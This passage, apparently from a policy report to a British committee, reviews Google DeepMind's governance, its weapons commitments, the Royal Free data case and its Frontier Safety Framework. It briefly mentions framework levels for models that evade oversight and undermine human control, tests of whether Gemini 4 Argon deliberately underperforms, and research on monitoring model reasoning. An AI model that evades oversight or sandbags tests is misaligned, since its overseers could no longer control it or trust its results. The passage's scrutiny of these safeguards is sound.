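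Google set up an outside council of its own in March 2019, which was to have eight members and meet four times that year. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that Google abolished it after little more than a week, amid controversy over several of the people it had chosen. Google said it was "going back to the drawing board".

DeepMind's founders were meanwhile negotiating for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those non-profit organisations use, because they believed a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and The Verge covered the report in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Instead, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google was covering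 DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which gave it little reason to give up control and left the founders in a weak bargaining position.

### Review inside Google

By 2024 Google DeepMind had publicly described two internal review bodies. Its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checked projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg led an AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks. Outsiders knew who led these bodies, but all three leaders worked for the company.

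Google has since become less specific about who makes these decisions. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, listed both councils among the bodies that would approve its response to a dangerous capability. The current edition, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), gives that job to "the appropriate governance function". The councils may well still exist, but the three-sentence section on governance does not name them or anyone else.

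Staff with ethical objections also seem to have had no obvious body to go to. One employee, who later wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind*, wanted Google to stop supplying the US Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 the employee asked Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, how to help. Dean suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether models could help with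 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the model builders were doing, according to Drecksler's summary of the report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google refused some requests to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind.

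Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. In April 2024, however, it had moved other responsibility teams into DeepMind to be, as *Building for our AI future* put it, "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The staff's worry about independence is reasonable because a lobbying department has its own interest in how dangerous the company's models appear, although distance from the model builders could make it easier to criticise them.

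### Autonomous weapons

DeepMind took no side on autonomous weapons in the words the committee quoted from paragraph 5.3, but it became more definite over the next two years. It launched Ethics & Society on the premise that "all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Article 36, a group that had campaigned on weapons during the inquiry, had been promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013.

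DeepMind acknowledged that working out what the phrase meant in practice would take research. In its review of the year, DeepMind (2017) also used the phrase to describe its technical safety team's aim of making future systems dependable. The phrase therefore covered two different problems, human control and reliability, since a perfectly reliable weapon can choose its own targets and a person can approve every strike by a weapon that sometimes malfunctions.

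In July 2018 DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. The signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against such weapons. The pledge had no legal force, and Google did not sign it.

Google had made its own promise a month earlier, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Pichai responded with AI principles under which Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. It would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training.

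Google removed that commitment on 4 February 2025. Hassabis explained the new principles in a post written with James Manyika, a Google executive who had been one of the six outside fellows of Ethics & Society. They cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons.

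There is a serious case for the change, since a democracy whose best AI companies refuse all weapons work may be worse defended than a rival whose companies accept it. But competition was always going to be the main pressure on such a promise, and Google dropped it when that pressure grew. DeepMind is not known to have withdrawn its signature from the 2018 pledge. The terms of its 2014 sale reportedly barred military use of its work, and it is unclear what became of that condition.

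The question became more pressing in 2026, when the US Department of Defense labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons with no human in the loop. Dean and others in the industry supported Anthropic's lawsuit in March. In April, Google and other companies stepped in to supply the department. Legislators can compare the 2018 and 2025 principles themselves, but they would have to rely on Google or a military customer to learn how that customer uses Google's models.

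### The Royal Free records

The patient data story published on the day of the committee's deadline led to the most thorough outside examination of any DeepMind project in this period. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, which DeepMind used to test Streams, its kidney app. Clinicians can normally share a patient's records without asking the patient when the sharing is for that patient's own care, and the trust relied on this. But most of the patients did not have a kidney injury, and the app was still being tested.

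Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The trust had not told patients enough about this use of their records, and they would not have expected it. Denham was also not persuaded that a test needed so many records. She ruled only against the trust because the Act placed its duties on the organisation that decided how to use the data, which in law was the trust. She imposed no fine, but the trust had to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful.

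The ruling was not against DeepMind, but Suleyman and Dominic King, who led its health work, wrote that they had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". They admitted that they had thought about what clinicians wanted but too little about being accountable to patients and the public. The work continued after the ruling, and by December 2017 four NHS trusts had agreements with DeepMind to use Streams.

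DeepMind had also appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers in July 2016 to examine its health business and publish annual reports. Unlike the ethics board, its members and findings were public. The panel lasted until Google moved the Streams team into a new health division, a plan it announced in November 2018. Critics said the move broke DeepMind's promise to keep patient data separate from Google. DeepMind replied that its NHS partners still controlled the data. DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily and could end it when its plans changed, but it could not opt out of oversight by the Information Commissioner.

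### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was the fourth edition in 23 months and still the newest in late September. The framework centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Each has a recommended level of security against theft of the model, on a scale based on one from the research organisation RAND.

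| Critical capability | What the model can do | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm | 2+ |
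| Acceleration of AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it tests how close the model is to these critical levels. An alert threshold below each level is meant to warn Google before a model reaches it. If a model reaches a critical level, Google adds safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone in the company's governance structure must accept that argument before release. Google can skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers.

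The 2026 edition also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". DeepMind's 2016 work on interruptible systems dealt with a much simpler version of this problem.

Google has left itself wide discretion. It may count a release as adding little risk if other companies' models are similarly capable and have weak safeguards. That is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model protects few people when similar ones are available elsewhere, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Google may also decide that a lower level of security is adequate. If a model poses a serious risk that Google has not brought under control, it says only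 that "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities".

The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the new edition an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgment and its limited external accountability. Both points seem right. Outsiders can check whether Google has published a policy, what has changed between editions and whether a model's safety report follows the policy, but they cannot rerun most of the tests or see the evidence behind a decision to release a model. In September 2025 California passed an act requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations.

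### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

British lawmakers' most direct complaint about Google DeepMind's safety promises concerned when it published safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and on outsiders' role in testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, but published no safety information until 16 April, when it issued a short document. It gave more detail on 28 April.

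In August 2025, 60 members of the Commons and Lords signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its word. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined its models. Google had earlier said that it had not yet published a report on the March release because the release was experimental.

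The lawmakers had the stronger argument. Members of the public could use the model in March, so any risk from its use began then, whatever Google called the release. The lawmakers could make this argument because both dates were public, but they had no comparable way to judge whether the tests were any good.

Google was more cautious with a more powerful model in 2026. On 30 September it said it would restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon and withhold it from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests. Outside testers make such a report more credible, but readers still rely on Google's account of most of the work.

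### The 2025 memorandum and the 2026 auditors

In December 2025 Google DeepMind and the UK Government signed a memorandum of understanding on AI opportunities and security. The company offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools, planned an automated laboratory in the UK for 2026 and agreed to do more safety research with the AI Security Institute. That research includes how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

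MPs can check whether the laboratory opens and whether the joint research appears. But the memorandum is not legally binding, and when the two sides signed it, the institute had no legal power to demand access to a model. The memorandum also gave the Government more to lose from a quarrel with the company, whose products the Government's institute tests. The standing commission the committee proposed in 2016 could have given ministers advice from people outside that relationship.

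The newest commitment is a White House accord on AI safety, which Google and five other companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists the other five as Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

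The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). It should be easy to find out in January whether Google has hired an auditor. The auditor's usefulness will depend on whether it can see unreleased models and internal test results, and on whether anyone outside Google can read its findings. A British select committee could ask for them, but the accord gives it no right to them.
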